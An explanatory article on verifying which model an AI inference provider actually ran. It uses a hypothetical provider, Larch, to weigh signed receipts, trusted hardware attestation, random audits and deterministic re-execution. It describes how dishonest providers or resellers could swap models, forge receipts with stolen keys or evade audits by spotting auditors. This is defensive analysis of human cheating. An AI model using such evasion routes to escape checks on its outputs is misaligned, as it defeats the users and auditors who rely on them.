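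Suppose the lease user had gone through a dishonest reseller and required a receipt from Larch. The reseller couldn't forge one without Larch's key, and a genuine receipt for an answer from the smaller model would refer to entry 7,305.

A cleverer reseller could run the 40-page lease through a cheap model, then ask larch-large to repeat the answer word for word. Larch would return the text with a genuine receipt for entry 7,311 and the user's own nonce. The reseller would pay Larch to process 300 words instead of 40 pages. The request hash would be the only sign of the trick, because it would match a request to repeat text rather than the user's question about the lease. A client that ignores hash mismatches because its usual gateway adds instructions would accept the answer. Such a client should require the gateway to provide a signed record of each change it makes.

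The reseller's remaining option is to leave the receipt out, which works only if the client accepts answers without one.

### A provider that signs the wrong entry

Suppose Larch is lying. On busy afternoons it runs larch-large at a lower numerical precision, which needs less hardware, and keeps signing receipts that name entry 7,311. The request hash matches because Larch received the real question, and the response hash matches because Larch hashed the real answer. The signature is valid because Larch owns the key. Entry 7,311 has been in the log since August, so the inclusion proof, the cosignatures and other users' reports all agree. Every check passes because none of them compares the entry with the model that ran.

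Even people who design receipts can overstate what they prove. Aqta (2026), the company behind Chueayen's draft, wrote in July that an outsider could use its receipts to verify what was decided. In August, Chueayen narrowed the claim to what the issuer's signing key "attested was decided".

The signature still makes the lie riskier for Larch. Without it, Larch could later say that the answer came from a trial, that the user had edited it, or that nobody had promised a particular precision. The receipt commits Larch to a specific claim for as long as the user keeps the file. Testimony from a former employee, a leaked server record or documents obtained by court order could contradict that claim years later. At a billion answers a day, Larch would issue about 42 million false receipts in an hour and couldn't take them back from users.

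An engineer who changes a prompt on a running server can produce a false receipt by accident, so a false receipt alone doesn't prove fraud. But if Larch's servers compare their files with the log at startup, someone has to disable that check or fake its result to serve the wrong weights, which would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

### A dispute over the lease

Suppose the answer was that subletting was allowed, although page 31 of the lease requires the landlord's consent. The user sublet the flat, lost the deposit, and now accuses Larch of using a cheaper configuration that afternoon. The user has saved the lease, the question, the answer, the receipt and its proof.

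| Party | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Larch's key signed this answer to this exact request and named entry 7,311 | which configuration wrote the answer |
| Larch | it has files that match the hashes in entry 7,311, and its server records mention that entry | that it used those files, since it could have written the records afterwards |
| A court's expert | everything the user can, and how entry 7,311 behaves, if Larch hands over the files | what happened in this request, except as a probability |

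The log helps the expert because it prevents Larch from handing over a better model for the test. The weights, prompt, filter and tool definitions must all match hashes that Larch published in August.

Suppose the expert submits the lease 1,000 times to each configuration. Entry 7,311 gives the wrong answer 4 times, and the lower-precision version gives it 200 times, so the wrong answer is 50 times as likely under the lower-precision version. If the expert had previously put the chance of a swap at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three. That justifies a closer look at Larch's servers, but it doesn't prove the accusation.

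Planned tests would be more convincing. If a consumer organisation had asked the same question 100 times that afternoon and kept every receipt, it would expect about 20 wrong answers from the cheaper configuration and probably none from the one in entry 7,311. Statistical tests can also compare a service's answers with those of the genuine model, but the test Zhang and colleagues tried missed 18.67% of known swaps.

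The user could be the one lying. The receipt stops the user from editing the answer or swapping in a different lease, but not from asking 50 times and presenting only the worst answer. Larch could produce receipts for the other 49, but these would be weak evidence because Larch has the key and could have fabricated them afterward. For receipts to be evidence against the user as well as Larch, the user's software would also have to sign each request.

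### Tying the signing key to a program

Larch could run the model in a TEE, so that an identified program, rather than Larch itself, supplies the entry number. This works only if the hardware's attestation covers the signing key. Under the AIR draft, a program on Amazon's Nitro system puts its public key in the attestation's user_data field. Intel's TDX has a 64-byte field for this purpose, so the program fills it with a SHA-512 hash of the receipt key, the connection key, a nonce and some labels.

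To confirm where a receipt came from, the client then does the following:

1. It obtains the attestation whose hash is in the receipt and verifies the hardware maker's signature.
2. It checks that the attestation covers the key that signed the receipt.
3. It compares the program measurements in the receipt with those in the attestation.
4. It compares the measurements with those of a program that someone has reviewed, and rejects debugging modes and outdated firmware.

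Tsyrulnikov describes an attack on clients that skip the second step. An intruder copies the signing key out of a running program, gets a fresh attestation for something else, and puts that attestation's hash into forged receipts. The signature is valid and the hash matches a genuine attestation, but the attestation doesn't cover the stolen key. The third step can also fall short on TDX, where the measurements that identify the application are optional in the receipt. A client that doesn't require them may confirm only which firmware and operating system started.

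Gaps remain even when all four steps succeed. The hardware usually makes its statement when the program starts. If Larch's program started on 20 November, the receipt shows that a key belonging to that program signed the lease answer on 1 December. An intruder who took over the program between those dates could have used the same key. The draft also leaves out graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in a large model. Tsyrulnikov tested it on a Google machine whose GPU had its own protection, but the receipt covered only the main processor.

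The scheme also depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have broken the isolation of several generations of these chips, and a dishonest provider has physical access to its own machines. A serious flaw would undermine every receipt that relied on the affected hardware. AIR has no way to revoke a compromised platform, so clients have to follow the manufacturer's security notices.

Tsyrulnikov's program is also unfinished, since it carries out the full procedure only on Nitro. On TDX, it keeps the startup attestation and the proof of the key in separate documents, so under the draft's rules those receipts don't count as evidence of a TEE.

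### What Phala's receipts prove

Phala's service already uses this kind of binding. Its gateway publishes a set of keys for signing receipts and encrypting connections. According to Phala's *Verify Attestation*, the client sends a fresh nonce, and the gateway returns an Intel attestation that covers the nonce and a hash of the whole key set. Each receipt repeats that hash, so the client can trace the signature back to the hardware.

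The receipt also gives its format version, its own identifier and the response's, and the address and method of the request. Phala lists seven kinds of event that the gateway can record:

| Event | Recorded data |
|---|---|
| request.received | hash of the request from the client |
| middleware.forwarded | hash of the request after internal processing |
| route.selected | the chosen route |
| request.forwarded | hash of the request sent to the model's provider |
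| upstream.verified | model, result of the check, whether the check was compulsory, and session identifier |
| response.received | hash of the provider's response |
| response.returned | hash of the response sent to the client |

The upstream.verified event covers the machine behind the gateway. If that machine fails the check, the gateway refuses to forward the request.

The claim about the weights matters most to a user who suspects a model swap. Phala says this claim is not generally proven, and that clients should treat "unknown" as unproven. Phala's *TCB and Claims* warns that a genuine GPU attestation doesn't always show that the GPU was attached to the protected machine that served the answer. The session also records whether that machine's firmware is out of date, and the client has to decide whether to accept outdated firmware. So a Phala receipt can prove what passed through the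 gateway, but the user may still have to trust the provider about the weights.

*Is private inference real yet?*, an outside registry that retests several such services every day, found problems that a client could easily miss. On 5 May 2026, it reported that Phala's models on the RedPill service started from a development version of the operating system, which included a login route for the operator. The hardware had measured this setup correctly, but Phala's client library doesn't check for development versions. The same day, another client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, a competing service, but received a Qwen model. It detected the swap by comparing the model's name with the one it had requested.

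Phala's receipts are also easy to lose. A user can fetch one only with the account key used to make the request, so a court couldn't retrieve it with the receipt's number alone. According to Phala's *TypeScript SDK*, the library keeps only the latest 32 exchanges, and the server controls how long receipts are kept. Anyone who may need a receipt as evidence should download it immediately, along with the session and the attestation.

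### Random audits

Larch can also keep its ordinary hardware and prove a small random sample of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this. The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to the full-precision model. With every answer, it also commits to the scores from which the model chose each token (a word or part of one). An auditor sends questions that look like an ordinary user's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer change the scores.

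At each step of the provider's answer, the proof program calculates the full-precision scores, compares them with the committed ones, and continues with the token that the user received. Letting the model generate a new answer wouldn't settle the matter, because tiny rounding differences can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

For example, suppose the reference model gives "not" a 68% chance of being the next word and "only" a 32% chance. If Larch's scores correspond to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.02, half the sum of the two differences. If a cheaper model gave 45% and 55%, the distance would be 0.23. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps under normal precision, 1.7% under lower precision, and 11% when a much smaller model wrote the answer. The auditor flags a response if too many of its steps have large distances.

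For a single response, the test caught lower precision only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. It caught a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time. The estimated false alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, but this figure comes from a statistical model because the team could test only a few thousand responses.

Such low rates can be enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a share α of requests and each audit catches a false response with probability d, the number of audits needed to leave it a chance η of escaping is:

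```
N = log(η) / log(1 - α × d)
```

With the lowest measured detection rates and a 95% chance of at least one alarm, the formula gives:

| What the provider does | Share of requests | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a smaller model | 10% | about 70 |
| Lowers the precision | 10% | about 2,300 |
| Uses a smaller model | 0.1% | about 7,100 |
| Lowers the precision | 0.1% | about 230,000 |

Random audits can catch a provider that cheats on a large scale to save money, but they would almost certainly miss a special configuration used for one journalist. They also fail if the provider can recognise the auditor, so the auditor needs accounts and questions that look ordinary. The design also covers invented charges, because each billed token has to correspond to a step in the proof. The team didn't test this separately.

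Recording and committing to the scores reduced a server's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At 3,000 audits a day, the proofs would take at most as long as 2.7 million ordinary answers, or 0.27% of the billion answers Larch produces daily. The provider also has to store about a kilobyte per token until the auditor has had time to request a proof. If Larch kept this data for an hour and a typical answer had 400 tokens, it would need about 17 TB of storage.

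Guo and colleagues' prototype made its proofs inside an Intel TEE, although they present the system as a way to avoid trusted hardware. A purely mathematical proof would remove that dependence but require much more computation.

### Running the answer again

Checking is harder because the same model usually doesn't give exactly the same answer every time. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel and may change the order from one run to the next.

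In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fixed the order, the software versions, the type of GPU and the seed for random choices. The results matched bit for bit in all 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 GPUs, and users waited 1.8% longer. But none of the results matched between an H100 and an older A100, so a checker needs the same type of GPU. Faulty memory also caused differences until the team turned on error correction.

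Under EigenAI, the operator signs a receipt listing the model, the GPU type, and hashes of the request and output, then publishes it with encrypted copies of the request and output. Anyone can challenge the result within a fixed period. If someone does, a committee of verifiers decrypts the texts inside TEEs, repeats the computation, and checks whether the new output matches the operator's byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get the operator's result, the operator loses money it had deposited.

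A single different byte is enough, so the committee doesn't have to explain why an answer looks suspicious. If Larch had served the lease answer this way, the expert could have settled the dispute with one rerun instead of 2,000. Alves and colleagues don't report how much computation a challenge takes, but every committee member has to run the whole model again. Members also need the model's weights, which are easy to get for an open model, but this is a serious obstacle for a company that keeps its weights secret.

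| Method | Answers it can check | Cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | every answer | about 20% for a protected H100, according to a measurement cited by Guo and colleagues | the hardware, a reviewed program and protected GPUs |
| Random audits | a small sample | up to 1% of capacity, plus the proofs | an auditor that the provider can't recognise |
| Re-execution | any answer that someone challenges in time | 1.8% more waiting time, plus a full rerun for each verifier | identical GPUs and access to the weights |

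Random audits suit Larch best, because its weights are secret and its strongest motive for cheating is to save money at scale. The audits could start with the existing receipts, because each audited answer's receipt identifies the log entry that the proof should match. A customer who fears being targeted personally needs a method that can cover every answer, such as a TEE with protected GPUs.

### Stolen keys, reused receipts and guessed questions

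Someone who steals key 2026-q4-03 can sign any text and name any entry until the key expires or Larch revokes it. If Larch logs the hash of every receipt, a forged receipt's hash will be missing from the log unless the thief also controls the logging system. But Larch could disown a genuine receipt by leaving its hash out, so users should check that the log contains the hashes of their important receipts.

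The nonce protects the client that chose it from reused receipts, but not a third party who sees the receipt later. For example, someone could submit one signed medical assessment to an insurer twice, as if it came from two examinations. Tsyrulnikov recommends storing the identifiers of earlier receipts and rejecting duplicates. A running number isn't enough, because a compromised program can sign any number. Two insurers would have to compare their lists to catch a receipt sent to both.

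Someone who finds a receipt with unsalted hashes can try ten billion likely questions in ten seconds, assuming a billion hashes a second. If Larch puts a secret 128-bit salt in front of the text before hashing it, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each question, far too many to try.

The request and the response should have separate salts, which Larch sends to the user outside the receipt. The user can then reveal the response and its salt to a court or a newspaper while keeping the request private. The salts should have a fixed length, so nobody can move characters between the salt and the text and claim that the same hash covers a different request.

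### Whether providers gain by signing

Providers have good reasons to hesitate to issue receipts. A receipt gives every dissatisfied customer evidence that the provider can't easily dispute. A provider that lowers the model's precision during busy hours to save money could no longer do so quietly, because it would have to either record the change in a public log or sign a false receipt. Receipts could also reduce sales. One company could pay for an analysis of a public document and pass it to 100 others, who would no longer need to ask the model themselves to be sure of the analysis's source.

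This last fear seems exaggerated. People can already copy the text, and most answers have little value to strangers because the questions concern someone's own lease, code or customers. The evidence against the provider is a more serious drawback, but mainly for providers that serve something other than what they sell.

Receipts also help honest providers. A researcher who tested Gemini-2.5-flash through one of the three resellers might have published that it answers only 37% of medical exam questions correctly. If Google signed its answers, a journal could require the receipts and notice that they were missing or were for requests that had been changed. A provider that signs every answer can also challenge a fake screenshot by asking for the receipt.

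Zhang and colleagues found that a higher price didn't predict a more faithful service. They compare this to a used-car market, where buyers can't recognise a good car and so won't pay extra for one. Receipts could help an honest provider stand out, but only if customers ask for them and someone occasionally checks whether the entries are true. Otherwise, a dishonest competitor can sign the same statements at no extra cost.

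A contract can make false statements expensive. If G is the provider's gain from cheating, S is the penalty and p is the chance of getting caught, Alves and colleagues calculate for their deposits that cheating doesn't pay when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × G. If Larch could save $2 million a year by lowering the precision and had a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $38 million. If random audits raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough.
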